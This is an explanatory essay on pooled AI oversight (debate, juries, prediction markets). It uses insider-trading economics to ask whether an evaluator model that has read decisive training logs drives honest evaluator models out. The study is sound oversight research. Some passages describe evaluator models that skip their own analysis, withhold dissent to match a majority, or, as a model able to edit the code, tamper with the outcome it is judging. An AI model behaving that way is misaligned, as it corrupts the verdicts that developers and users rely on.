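# Whether agents with privileged information crowd out honest evaluators in AI oversight

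## How many evaluators are combined to oversee AI, and what privileged information is

Developers of AI systems increasingly rely on AI models to check the work of other models, because people cannot read all of it and sometimes could not tell whether it was right. Pooled oversight means judging an AI system's work by combining the reports of several evaluators, through a debate, a jury or a market. This lets the evaluators correct one another's mistakes. If one evaluator knows something decisive that the others cannot find out, its knowledge may improve the verdict, but its presence may also discourage the others from contributing. Economists have long disagreed over the same question about insiders, who trade in financial markets on information the public lacks.

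Suppose a developer asks ten models whether the code of a new AI system hides a flaw. Nine of them can read the code and run tests on it, which takes computing time. The tenth can too, but it has also seen the system's training logs, and an entry there settles the question. The nine cannot get the logs and do not know which of the ten has read them. The tenth model is the privileged agent, and the other nine are honest evaluators, which report what they believe and must spend effort to learn anything useful.

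### Debate, jury and market

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the oldest of the three schemes. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each agent aims only to win. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If one debater says that a function is safe, the other can point to the line of code where it fails, and the argument narrows to something the judge can check.

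In 2018 nobody could build debaters that reasoned better than a human judge, so Irving and colleagues used debaters that had more information than the judge. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, each committed to a claim about which digit it was, and they took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that acted as the judge. The classifier was right 59.4 per cent of the time when given six random pixels, and 88.9 per cent of the time when an honest and a lying debater chose the six pixels. Both debaters saw the whole image, whereas the training logs give one debater information that the other lacks. Irving and colleagues warned that debate needs debaters of roughly equal strength, and that debating a coin flip is useless if the coin stays hidden. A log entry that only one debater has read, and cannot show, creates nearly the same problem.

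Debate can involve more than two agents. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) analyses a version in which the agents answer one after another, each seeing the earlier answers, and debate only if their answers differ. If every later agent copied the first answer, there would be no debate.

On a jury, each model judges alone and a fixed rule combines the verdicts. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller models from different families judged better than one large model, at less than a seventh of the cost. The rule determines how much influence one informed juror has. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies juries that accept a piece of database code only if every model agrees. Under that rule, the model that has read the logs could block the new system by itself but could not approve it by itself. Under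 majority rule, it has only one vote in ten, so nine mistaken jurors would outvote it.

In a market, the models trade contracts on a claim, such as a contract that pays one dollar if the code hides a flaw and nothing otherwise. If the price is 30 cents, a model that estimates a 50% chance of a flaw expects to profit by buying. Its purchase raises the price, which the other models may take as evidence of a flaw, and the final price is the models' combined estimate. If the developer subsidises an automated market maker, models can trade without waiting for a partner. The market maker can use a market scoring rule, which pays each trader according to how much its trade improved the forecast.

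Such a contract can pay out only after somebody has established whether the flaw was there, which may never happen for the hardest questions in oversight. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes having models bet instead on what a human will come to believe. One model predicts what the human will think about a question at the end of the process. A second model, the adversary, writes whatever argument will move the human furthest from that prediction. The predictor then revises its prediction, and the cycle repeats until the predictions stop changing. The developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary. The predictor is like a market maker posting a price, and the adversary is like a trader who profits by shifting it. Once no further argument can shift the prediction, it is an estimate of what the human would believe after hearing all the arguments.

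For this to work, both models must care only about the current step. An adversary that planned ahead would release what it knows in small pieces and collect a reward for each. A commenter on the post objected that the predictor learns what a human would conclude from the arguments shown, while debate at its best should deliver the conclusion from a far larger tree of possible arguments. The commenter also noted the worry that a human who has stopped changing their mind may still be wrong. For the question of crowding out, it matters more that Hubinger's market has a single trader, so there are no others to drive away unless a designer adds them.

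Holmes (2024) built a toy version without the training steps in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller test in *From Competition to Coordination*, using the same model as market maker and trader. The market maker stated a claim, its reasons and a probability, and the trader argued for the largest possible change. The exchange ended after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. Compared with the market maker's first answer, accuracy in the Qwen family of models rose on average by 6 to 10 percentage points across five sets of questions. The GPT and Llama families gained 2.7 and 5.0 points on questions about common misconceptions and lost about a point on questions of justice. These gains were modest, even though the test was generous to the method. Under the stopping rule, a probability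 that has just crossed from 0.45 to 0.6 can count as settled, and the comparison with a first answer does not separate the effect of trading from the effect of thinking for longer. Gho and colleagues also assumed good faith on both sides, and because one model played both parts, neither side knew anything the other did not.

### Why pooling should help

Pooling evaluators' verdicts can improve accuracy. If each of the nine evaluators without the logs is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right about 90 per cent of the time, because at least five would have to be wrong at once for the majority to be wrong. Real models share many of their errors, so the ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, but some of the gain remains.

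The benefit of combining evaluators depends on what information each one holds. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) found that forecasting models benefited from deliberation because each held evidence the others lacked. Forecasts got worse when every agent read all the evidence, and no other change to the design made a clear difference. Traders in a market must also infer what the others know from price movements. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three models one or two private signals each and let them trade on a yes-or-no claim that the combined signals settled. The typical market gave the true answer a probability close to 1 in the two easier designs and 0.73 in a harder one. In the hardest design, which required more than two levels of reasoning about what others know, the probability was 0.5, no better than chance.

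### Privileged information, skill and motive

Private evidence is much of the reason for pooling evaluators. Information is privileged when it is decisive and the other participants cannot obtain it, however hard they work. In Galanis's markets every trader held a piece of the answer and none held a privileged position, whereas in the code review one model holds the whole answer.

Greater skill is different from privileged information. A model that is better at reading code reaches conclusions that other models could also reach with more time or computing power, and it can usually show them how. Prediction markets illustrate the difference. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.72 million accounts on Polymarket, a betting platform, in which about 3 per cent of accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. That is some 54,000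 accounts, yet the analysis identified only 1,950 as possible cases of trading on non-public information. In a clearer case, US regulators took action in April 2026 against a soldier who they alleged had used classified intelligence to bet on a contract about Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro.

Having privileged information is also different from having a motive to mislead. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a committee of five models chooses a keynote speaker, and one of the models has an undisclosed tie to the weakest candidate. The tie gives it a motive to mislead the others but no better knowledge of who would speak well. A model can also have privileged information without a motive to mislead. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models rank items for survival after a shipwreck or a crash on the moon, and gave one member all of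 the experts' reasoning. In some teams, all four were copies of the same small model, so the informed member was no more capable than the rest, and it had no reason to deceive them. Similarly, the model that has read the training logs may be honest and the weakest programmer of the ten.

### How honest evaluators might drop out

The worry about privileged agents draws on adverse selection, in which people lose by dealing with better-informed parties they cannot identify. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates this with used cars. Sellers know whether a car is good and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price, and owners of good cars keep them. In the paper's numerical example, the cars on offer at any price *p* have an average quality of *p*/2. Buyers value a car at 1.5 times its quality, so the average car is worth only 3*p*/4 to them, and no cars are sold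 at any price. Honest evaluators in a market are in the same position as Akerlof's buyers, because any trade they make may be with the model that has read the logs.

Crowding out is the loss of honest evaluators' contribution because a privileged agent is present. It can take four forms:

- Exit: an evaluator declines to take part. A model that reads code carefully finds that it keeps losing money to a trader who has seen the logs, and stops trading.
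- Reduced effort: an evaluator takes part but no longer pays to learn anything. It expects the logs to decide the matter, so it votes without running the tests. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar habit in models that skip their own derivation and side with a simulated crowd.
- Withheld dissent: an evaluator disagrees privately but publicly states the majority's answer. It has found a suspicious function, hears the others call the code clean, and calls it clean too.
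- Lost influence: an evaluator states its view, but the pooled verdict gives it little or no weight. The judge knows that somebody has read the logs and discounts everyone who seems not to have.

These losses differ in size and in how easy they are to see. In the earlier example, nine evaluators are each right 70 per cent of the time, and their majority is right 90 per cent of the time, not counting the privileged agent's vote. If four of them exit, the majority of the remaining five is right 84 per cent of the time. If the four stay but vote by tossing a coin, the majority of all nine is right only 76 per cent of the time, so an evaluator that votes at random can do more harm than one that leaves. If the four instead copy the majority of the other five, accuracy is 84 per cent, as with exit, but the developer sees a majority of at least seven to two and may trust it far too much.

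Whether any of this happens in AI oversight is still a matter of inference, because as of December 2026 no published experiment appears to have added a privileged agent to an oversight scheme and measured whether the honest evaluators withdraw. The work of Pappu and colleagues comes nearest, but there the informed member lost influence, because teams averaged its view with the others' even when they knew who the expert was. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one of three debating models a true or a false passage. On commonsense questions, correctly informing one model produced 48 to 81 per cent of the gain from informing all three. They measured accuracy and how often the other models switched sides, but not whether those models had stopped reasoning independently.

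Exit has been observed only outside AI oversight. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 models could buy services from better-informed sellers or stay out of the market. In unregulated markets that ran only once, all the buyers stayed out unless the sellers were instructed to maximise the joint payoff. When markets with self-interested sellers ran for sixteen rounds, falling prices drew in nearly all the buyers from the fourth round on, although the sellers kept cheating them. Models can evidently avoid a better-informed party, but they do not do so reliably, even when dealing with it loses them money.

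There is little direct evidence, so the dispute is about which parts of the economics apply to AI oversight. One position is that a privileged agent takes the rewards that skilled evaluators would have earned, so they stop investing in knowledge and the pool loses more than the agent adds. Another is that oversight needs the privileged agent most, because its bets or arguments add a fact to the verdict that the others could not have found with any amount of effort. A third is that AI evaluators cannot be driven out as traders are, because the developer decides who takes part and can reward evaluators for their work whether or not they profit from one another.

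## The case that an informed agent drives skilled evaluators out

The case against privileged agents holds only if skilled evaluators stop working and the pool loses more from their absence than it gains from the agent. A short calculation shows why evaluators would stop. Determining whether the loss exceeds the gain requires a fuller model, in which the answer depends on how many evaluators were working at the start.

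### The cost of trading with someone who may know the answer

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, worked out how a market maker protects itself against traders who know more than it does. We can apply their model to the one-dollar contract on a flaw in the code, assuming a 50% chance that a flaw exists. Traders arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells a single contract. A share *m* of them are insiders, who know whether the flaw exists. The rest are noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to information and lose to the insiders on average. Half of the noise traders buy and half sell. The market maker cannot tell insiders from noise traders, and competition from other market makers forces it to set prices at which it breaks even.

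If the code has a flaw, all the insiders and half of the noise traders buy, so the next trader buys with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)/2 = (1 + *m*)/2. If the code is clean, only noise traders buy, and the probability is (1 − *m*)/2. These two probabilities add up to one, and the two cases were equally likely beforehand, so the probability of a flaw after a purchase is (1 + *m*)/2. The market maker has to charge that much. By the same reasoning, it pays only (1 − *m*)/2 to a trader who sells. The gap between the two prices is *m*. If a tenth of the traders are insiders, for example, the market maker sells at 55 cents and buys at 45.

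An honest evaluator runs its tests and puts the chance of a flaw at 70 per cent. Its expected profit from buying is 20 cents if there are no insiders, 15 cents if a tenth of the traders are insiders, and nothing if *m* is 0.4, because the price is then 70 cents. An evaluator that arrives at 30 per cent and wants to sell also expects no profit when *m* is 0.4. If tests cost money, both will give up at a lower *m*. With computing costs of 10 cents per contract, testing is no longer profitable once *m* reaches 0.2. Skilled evaluators also reduce one another's profits, since the market maker must allow for their skill too. If a fifth of the traders are evaluators of this kind, the value of *m* at which expected profit reaches zero falls from 0.4 to 0.32, even when tests are free.

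The gap between the prices narrows as trading goes on, because each trade reveals some of what the insiders know, but this does not make the evaluator return to trading. Each purchase multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 + *m*)/(1 − *m*), and the market maker's selling price already includes that increase. The evaluator's tests multiply the odds by 7/3, so the evaluator's estimate exceeds the selling price only if *m* is below 0.4, whatever the odds were before.

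In this model, the price keeps moving towards the truth after evaluators leave, because the insiders go on trading. If insiders are a tenth of the traders, it takes about 230 trades on average to bring the odds to 99 to 1 in favour of the right answer. If they are four tenths, which is just enough to drive the evaluator out, it takes about 15.

Glosten and Milgrom found that insiders can shut a market down. Noise traders may refuse to trade at a bad price, which may leave the market maker with nobody from whom to recover its losses to insiders. In one of their examples, a share is worth either 1 or 11, and noise traders value it at anything from nothing to twice its expected worth. If the higher value has a one-in-five chance and 30 per cent of traders are insiders, the market maker loses money at every selling price, so nobody can buy. With some other preferences among noise traders, buying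 and selling both stop. The market then stays closed until the insiders leave or the news comes out another way, because without trades the insiders' knowledge cannot affect the price. This cannot happen if noise traders trade at any price.

### A bookmaker with the option of closing

*Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders* (Shin, 1991) studies a bookmaker who sets the odds on a contest when some gamblers know more about it than he does. Economists mostly cite the paper for its formula, which gives odds that make unlikely winners look likelier than they are. The bookmaker can also withdraw, which matters more for crowding out. According to the summary in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026), he does so once insiders become common enough, and the market stops working.

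Whelan (2023), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, generalised the model and calculated how common insiders must be for its result to hold. Insiders back the winner at any odds that return more than their stake. Other bettors judge the chances for themselves and bet only if the odds look fair to them. When the bookmaker offers worse odds, he pays insiders less but also loses some of the other bettors, whose losses cover those payments.

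Suppose two teams are evenly matched, ordinary bettors put one team's chances at anywhere from 44 to 56 per cent, and handling a bet costs the bookmaker 2 per cent of the stake. Ordinary bettors have $975 between them and insiders have $25, or 2.5 per cent of the money. Under Whelan's formula, the bookmaker's best payout is about $1.87 for each dollar staked. At those odds the ordinary bettors stake about $390. The bookmaker expects to make about $18 from them and lose about $22 to the insiders, so he does better by closing. Whelan found that when insiders hold 2.5 per cent of the money, a game is profitable for the bookmaker only if the favourite is more than 67 per cent likely to win. When they hold 5 per cent, the favourite must be more than 85 per cent likely to win, and when they hold more than that, every game loses money.

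These thresholds are low because the ordinary bettors' beliefs are roughly accurate. Shin had assumed that their beliefs bear no relation to the truth, and under that assumption the bookmaker in Whelan's calculations makes large profits even when a tenth of the money belongs to insiders. Insiders can shut down a market more easily when the ordinary participants are competent, because those participants do not lose enough to cover the insiders' winnings. Competent AI evaluators would be in the same position as these bettors. This threatens them only if whoever runs their market has to break even, and a developer does not. Even some commercial markets survive heavy insider activity, and Bartlett and O'Hara found market makers on the exchange Kalshi doing well in such markets.

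### Professionals who pay for what they know

An honest evaluator's contribution begins with the decision to become skilled, but neither of these models includes that decision. Fishman and Hagerty (1992) included it in *Insider Trading and the Efficiency of Stock Prices*, where they asked whether an insider makes the market price more or less accurate once the other traders have adjusted.

The model runs in four steps:

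1. Professionals, such as securities analysts, decide whether to pay a cost *F* for a noisy signal of what a share is worth. One insider gets a more accurate signal free.
2. Every informed trader sends in a single order to buy or sell, without seeing anyone else's. Each knows that a larger order moves the price further against it, and orders less for that reason.
3. Noise traders send in orders of random size.
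4. The market maker sees only the sum of all the orders. It sets the price equal to the expected value of the share given that sum, and so breaks even on average.

Fishman and Hagerty measure how informative the price is about the true value by price precision, which is one divided by the variance that remains in the value once the price is known. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error. If *h* is the precision of what everybody knows before trading starts, a trader whose signal has precision *t* adds *ht*/(2*h* + *t*) to the precision of the price.

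That is less than the trader knows, since publishing its signal would raise precision by the full *t*. In the market, the trader holds back to protect its profit, and the better its information, the more of it stays hidden. With *h* equal to 1, a trader whose signal has precision 1 adds 1/3 to precision, and one whose signal has precision 10 adds 0.83. Even an insider who knows the exact value adds only 1.

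The argument depends on this ceiling. A perfectly informed insider contributes only as much to the price as 1 + 2*h*/*t* professionals, where *h* is the precision of the common starting knowledge and *t* is the precision of each professional's signal. That equals three professionals if their signals are as precise as the starting knowledge, 1.2 if they are ten times as precise, and 21 if they are a tenth as precise. Any harm therefore depends on how many professionals the insider drives away and how precise their signals were.

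### From ten professionals to six

To see how the departures come about, suppose the starting knowledge, the professionals' signals and the noise trade all have a precision of 1, and the insider knows the exact value. With *n* professionals, each one's expected trading profit before paying *F* is √2/((3 + *n*)√*n*) without the insider and 2/((6 + *n*)√(9 + 2*n*)) with it. If *F* is about 0.0344, ten professionals just break even without the insider.

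All the profit comes from the noise traders' losses. Without the insider, these total 0.344, and the ten professionals share them equally. If the insider joins and all ten stay, the noise traders lose about the same amount, 0.337, but the insider takes 31 per cent of it. Each professional's share drops from 0.0344 to 0.0232, which no longer covers the cost of the signal. Professionals then leave until those who remain can cover that cost, which first happens when six are left.

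| Case | Professionals at work | Profit of each before cost | Price precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = 0.0344, no insider | 10 | 0.0344 | 4.33 |
| Insider arrives, nobody leaves | 10 | 0.0232 | 5.33 |
| Insider arrives, three leave | 7 | 0.0321 | 4.33 |
| Insider arrives, four leave | 6 | 0.0364 | 4.00 |
| *F* = 0.2, no insider | 2 | 0.2000 | 1.67 |
| Insider arrives, both leave | 0 | – | 2.00 |

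If all the professionals had kept working, the insider would have raised the price's precision from 4.33 to 5.33. But four of them leave, so precision falls to 4.0. When there are only two professionals at the start, the insider drives out both, and the price still becomes more precise because one perfectly informed trader reveals more than the two professionals did.

The row with seven professionals shows why the decline continues past the break-even point. Seven professionals and the insider would make the price exactly as precise as ten professionals did alone. But the market maker knows that the total may include an insider's order, so it now raises the price about 7 per cent more than before for each share bought. Trading is therefore less profitable for the seven than it was for the ten, even though the price is no more accurate, and at least one more professional must leave.

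Fishman and Hagerty proved this in general as their Proposition 1. The result depends on how many professionals, together with the insider, would make the price as precise as it is without an insider. If that number is above zero, the insider makes the price less precise. If it is zero or below, the insider alone makes the price at least as precise as all the professionals did. In the example, the dividing line between the two cases is a market that starts with three professionals.

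The damage in the example is modest. If the pool starts with four professionals, all four leave and precision falls from 2.33 to 2.0. If it starts with twenty, four leave and precision falls from 7.67 to 7.33. In both cases, the insider adds as much precision as three professionals, so the net loss is one professional's contribution. The forgone improvement is larger, because the insider could have raised precision by one unit if the professionals had stayed.

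### Better information, worse prices

Under Proposition 2, a better-informed insider makes the price less precise as long as some professionals are still working. In the market of ten, an insider no better informed than a professional replaces one of them, and precision stays at 4.33. If the insider's signal is four times as precise as theirs, about 7.8 professionals remain and precision falls to 4.27 (like Fishman and Hagerty, this ignores the fact that professionals come in whole numbers). If the insider knows the exact value, 6.4 remain and precision falls to 4.14. As the insider's signal improves, it takes more of the profit, while the amount it reveals approaches the ceiling of 1. Once the last professional has left, there is nobody else to drive out, so better information does make the price more precise.

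With an insider, the traders as a group know more, but the price reveals less of what they know. Proposition 3 shows why by holding the total amount of information fixed and varying only who has it. Suppose ten units of precision are available and *h* is 1. If ten traders share them equally, the price has a precision of 4.33. If one trader has 5.5 units and the other nine have half a unit each, the precision falls to 3.53. If a single trader has all ten, it is 1.83. Price precision increases with the number of traders, and for a given number it is highest when all are equally well informed. Fishman and Hagerty used this result to argue for equal access to information because it makes prices more accurate, whereas lawyers had usually argued for it on grounds of fairness.

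Harm is likely under the conditions that draw many professionals into a market, which are cheap research, plenty of noise trading, and an insider whose advantage is not overwhelming. Fishman and Hagerty inferred that insider trading probably makes prices less accurate for large companies, which many analysts follow, and more accurate for small ones. In oversight, the equivalent of a large company would be a question that many evaluators can investigate easily, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. A privileged agent would do less harm on a question so hard that only one or two evaluators would attempt it.

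Fishman and Hagerty found that the people in charge of a market may prefer to let a harmful insider in. A company's shareholders can pay a manager less if the manager also profits from trading, and when professionals leave, the shareholders no longer bear the cost of their research. The harm from a less accurate price falls partly on others. In an extension of the model, a rival firm uses the share price to decide how much to produce, and it makes worse decisions when the price is less precise. This benefits the company's own shareholders, although Fishman and Hagerty warn that the result could change if, for instance, the rival had limited capacity. A developer could be similarly tempted to let in a well-informed agent if that reduced its spending on evaluators while the harm from a wrong verdict fell on its users.

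### How much rests on the assumptions

The result is sensitive to *F*, each professional's research cost. If *F* in the example were 0.031 instead of 0.0344, exactly ten professionals would still work without the insider. But seven would now stay when the insider arrived, and precision would be 4.33 with or without the insider. Fishman and Hagerty acknowledge in a footnote that when the number of professionals must be a whole number, an insider can even raise precision in cases where it would fall under Proposition 1.

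They attach a larger caveat to the assumption that all professionals pay the same *F*. If costs differ, the professionals with the highest costs leave first, and those with lower costs can accept smaller profits. Suppose the ten professionals' costs rise in steps of 0.003, from 0.0074 to 0.0344. All ten still work without the insider. With the insider, only two leave, and precision rises from 4.33 to 4.67. Rising costs can therefore reverse the result. Among AI evaluators, a panel of copies of one model fits the equal-cost assumption almost exactly, because the same tests cost the same to run on each copy. A panel drawn from different model families, some cheap to run and others expensive, should lose fewer members.

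Strategic trading is a more contested assumption. Fishman and Hagerty report that in 1988 George reached the opposite conclusion, that insiders make prices more precise, using a model of competitive traders who are each too small to affect the price. In that model, the value of a signal depends only on how much the price already reveals. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, by Grossman and Stiglitz, had argued in 1980 that prices can reflect only part of what informed traders know, since otherwise nobody would earn back the cost of research. So when competitive professionals leave, the price reveals less and research becomes worth paying for again, which stops the departures before the price becomes less precise than it was without insiders. In Fishman and Hagerty's model, the value of a professional's signal also depends on who else is informed, because a well-informed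 insider places large orders in the same direction and takes much of the profit.

Fishman and Hagerty defended their choice with evidence that insiders trade on a large scale. Meulbroek studied 320 people whom US regulators prosecuted for insider trading. On the days when they traded, their orders averaged 41.7 per cent of total volume, with a median of 11.3 per cent. These figures probably overstate the typical insider's share, because people who get caught may be those who traded most heavily. The assumption needs less defence for a small market among AI models. If ten models trade through an automated market maker, every trade moves the price, and each model has a reason to take that into account. George's competitive traders would better describe a market with thousands of participants.

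How long trading lasts also matters. Fishman and Hagerty's informed traders each place only one order, which is why even a perfectly informed insider reveals so little. In Glosten and Milgrom's market, trading continues, and the price eventually reflects everything the insiders know. If a privileged agent holds the whole answer and can trade on it repeatedly, the price on that question eventually becomes just as accurate without the evaluators. The concern about crowding out is stronger when the market closes early, or when the evaluators would have found something the agent does not know.

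Professionals in the model can also leave whenever they like, and they know about the insider before they decide whether to pay. If the ten professionals in the example did not know about the insider, each would pay 0.0344 and earn 0.0232, losing about a third of its outlay. The price would then reach a precision of 5.33. Evaluators that never learn of the privileged agent, or never learn from their losses, would keep working.

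An evaluator that has to take part may still stop doing research, and the effect depends on the scheme. In a market, it becomes one more noise trader. For a given number of professionals, more noise trading doesn't change price precision in this model, because the informed traders increase their orders to match, but it does increase their profits. If the noise traders' orders were about 50% larger, all ten professionals would earn enough to stay alongside the insider. On a jury, the evaluator's vote still counts in full even though it is uninformed.

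## The case that the informed agent is the one oversight most needs

Developers pool evaluators to find out something they do not know. In the code review, a developer that excludes the model with the training logs to protect the other nine evaluators loses the answer it was looking for. Supporters of the opposite position therefore want to attract and pay the best-informed participant, even if its presence leaves the others worse off.

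More evaluators would be a poor substitute for an informed agent. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* are together worth about 3.5 independent judges. If every pair shares errors to the same extent, that implies a correlation of about 0.2 between any two judges, and adding more judges like these would never make the group worth five independent ones. An entry in the logs is not subject to this limit because it is new evidence.

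### Paying insiders for what they reveal

In *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966), the legal scholar Henry Manne argued that people who trade with insiders do not lose by it, and that trading profits are a sensible way to pay the people who create a company's valuable news.

Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, repeat the first argument. Most people sell shares because they need the money or want to rebalance their savings, and would sell whether or not an insider was buying. If an insider is buying, these sellers get a higher price.

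An insider's purchase can raise the price the next noise trader gets for selling, but insiders don't benefit noise traders as a group. In Glosten and Milgrom's market for the code contract, with insiders making up a tenth of the traders, the market maker at first pays sellers 45 cents. Without insiders it would pay 50. After one insider buys, it pays 50, so the next noise trader to sell gets 5 cents more, but this only restores what the risk of meeting an insider had taken away. Since the market maker breaks even, noise traders as a group lose exactly what insiders win.

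Manne's second argument has drawn more criticism. Macey and Enriques cite the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge, who objects that an insider's profits do not reliably reflect what the insider contributed, and that insiders gain by delaying news while they trade on it. In the code review, the tenth model did nothing to produce the logs. The market pays it for disclosure and the other nine for research, and without a subsidy both payments come from the same noise traders' losses.

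Disclosure is worth more in a prediction market, which exists to produce an accurate price. Robin Hanson, an economist who helped develop the market scoring rule, has argued for such markets for nearly 40 years. When the large platforms were tightening their rules against insiders in April 2026, he replied, "You want them trading" (Roytburg, 2026, *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*). He reasoned that these markets are meant to inform decisions, so their prices should be as accurate as possible.

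Hanson accepted that organisations may use contracts to protect their secrets, but not that everyone else should have to help. By his test, a law that stops government employees from trading should also stop them from talking to reporters. He gave uninformed traders the advice he gives his students about poker, which is to leave if you can't see the fool at the table, because it's you. If all the uninformed traders left, insiders would have nobody to win from.

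Legal scholars Macey and Enriques similarly argued in 2026 that share prices matter because they direct capital and protect savings, while the only thing of social value a prediction market produces is its price. Informed trading usually improves that price, so they would allow it unless the trader breached a duty of confidence. They would focus on manipulation and stop exchanges from listing contracts whose outcome a trader can influence.

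The business-law scholars Todd Haugh, John Holden and Matthew Turk illustrate the distinction with two cases in *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A 21-year-old stood outside the Super Bowl stadium, timed rehearsals of the national anthem with a stopwatch, and reportedly made more than $50,000 betting on its length. In France, officials are investigating whether someone pointed a hair dryer at an airport temperature sensor to win bets on the weather. The first trader improved the forecast, whereas the second, if the suspicion is right, changed the reading being forecast. By the same reasoning, a model that has read the training logs should be allowed to bet on a flaw in the code, but a model that can edit the code should not. The duty of confidence is less of an obstacle, because the logs belong to the developer, which can give the model permission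 to use them.

A market also suits a developer that does not know which of the ten models has read the logs. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) points out that a market's operator does not need to know how information is distributed among the traders. Whichever model is informed can move the price by betting heavily.

### Who gains and who loses in Leland's model

Leland (1992), in *Insider Trading*, set the benefits of insider trading against its costs. His model contains four groups:

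- An insider knows exactly what a share will be worth, and allows for the fact that its own orders move the price.
- Outsiders know the share's average worth and the current price. They dislike risk, and each is too small to affect the price.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts.
- A firm issues more shares, and so invests more, when the share price is higher.

The current price reflects half of any surprise in the share's value. Suppose a share will be worth 20 cents more than the market expects. Each share the insider buys raises the price by the same amount, so the insider's profit per share falls steadily from 20 cents towards zero. Total profit is highest when the price has risen by 10 cents, so the insider stops buying there. With more noise trading, the insider can buy more shares before the price rises that far, but the price still reflects half of the surprise.

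Leland worked through a case with roughly realistic figures, in which a share is worth 1 on average and the firm's investment does not respond to the price. The average price is 0.92 without the insider, because outsiders want compensation for risk, and 0.96 with the insider, because the price resolves some of the uncertainty in advance. Price precision nearly doubles, which is also what one perfectly informed insider achieves on its own in Fishman and Hagerty's model. But the market becomes much less liquid, with a random order of a given size moving the price about 13 times as far.

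Leland measured each group's welfare as the certain sum it would accept in place of its risky position. The outsiders' welfare falls by more than half when the insider is allowed to trade, and the noise traders' losses rise from 0.0093 to 0.0197. The welfare of the firm's original owners, who sell their shares at a better price, rises from 0.920 to 0.940. Total welfare, including the insider's gain, falls slightly from 0.9508 to 0.9501.

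Better prices can reverse that small loss if they improve investment, even if investment responds only weakly to price. The total rises once a price increase of 10 cents leads the firm to issue about 0.6 per cent more shares. Outsiders and noise traders still lose. Leland's verdict is therefore mixed, even though the outsiders in his model cannot do research and so cannot be discouraged from it. He noted that if they could do research, as in Fishman and Hagerty's work, there would be a further reason to restrict insiders.

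In AI oversight, the counterpart of investment is what the developer does with the verdict. If a high price on the flaw contract can stop a release, the privileged agent's knowledge may be worth far more than the money evaluators lose to that agent, but if the release will go ahead regardless, the agent only takes their money.

Leland also found that an insider's trades are worth less to a firm whose managers already know what the insider knows. Similarly, a developer that has read its own logs learns nothing from a model that bets on what they contain. The argument for the privileged agent is strongest when nobody at the developer has noticed or understood the decisive log entry.

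### Evidence that informed traders move prices

Meulbroek's *An Empirical Analysis of Illegal Insider Trading* (1992) used regulators' records of illegal trades to test whether insider trading affects share prices. On days when insiders traded, the share's abnormal return (its return beyond what the wider market would explain) averaged 3 per cent. Almost half of the rise in share prices before takeover announcements happened on days when insiders traded. The price response depended on how much the insider traded and on other features of the trades, which suggests that other traders recognised the orders as informed.

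Hanson makes a stronger claim, that half of a share's move comes before the announcement and that insider trading causes half of that early move. That would make insiders responsible for about a quarter of the whole adjustment. Meulbroek's figures show only when prices rose, and leaked rumours may have helped push them up on the days insiders traded. On the other hand, regulators miss many insiders, and the days those insiders traded would be counted as ordinary days. The figures also don't show whether analysts did less research because insiders were active, so they support the claim that insiders add information to today's price but don't settle the later effects.

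For prediction markets, the main evidence is the analysis of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung published as *Prediction Market Accuracy* in 2026. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, explains how they picked out the small minority that moved prices towards the truth, 3.14 per cent of accounts, using a test called sign randomisation:

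1. Take everything an account traded, and keep the events, contracts, sizes, prices and times as they were.
2. For each event, decide at random whether to reverse the account's bets, so that buying becomes selling. All bets on the same event reverse together, because they are usually parts of one position.
3. Work out the profit the account would have made, and repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Call the account a skilled winner if its real profit beats at least 95 per cent of the simulated ones.

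An account that wins nine of ten equal bets, each made at 50 cents on a separate event, counts as skilled, because picking sides at random would do at least as well only about 1 per cent of the time. With eight wins it counts as lucky, because that figure rises to 5.5 per cent.

A 5 per cent threshold lets through up to one unskilled account in twenty, so the 3.14 per cent figure does not by itself show that anyone was skilled. Better evidence is that 44 per cent of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on events the researchers had held back. At most about 5 per cent would have passed again by luck alone, so at least two fifths must have had a lasting advantage. The skilled accounts' orders also predicted both the next price change and the final outcome.

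These accounts were "informed" in a broad sense. Nechepurenko lists traders who could pass the test: a sports bettor who reads injury news quickly, a weather modeller, an arbitrageur, a journalist with good contacts, and an insider with state secrets. The test cannot tell them apart. It also misses an insider who bets on one event and then stops trading, because reversing a single bet gives only two possible results, so the real one can never beat 95 per cent of the simulations.

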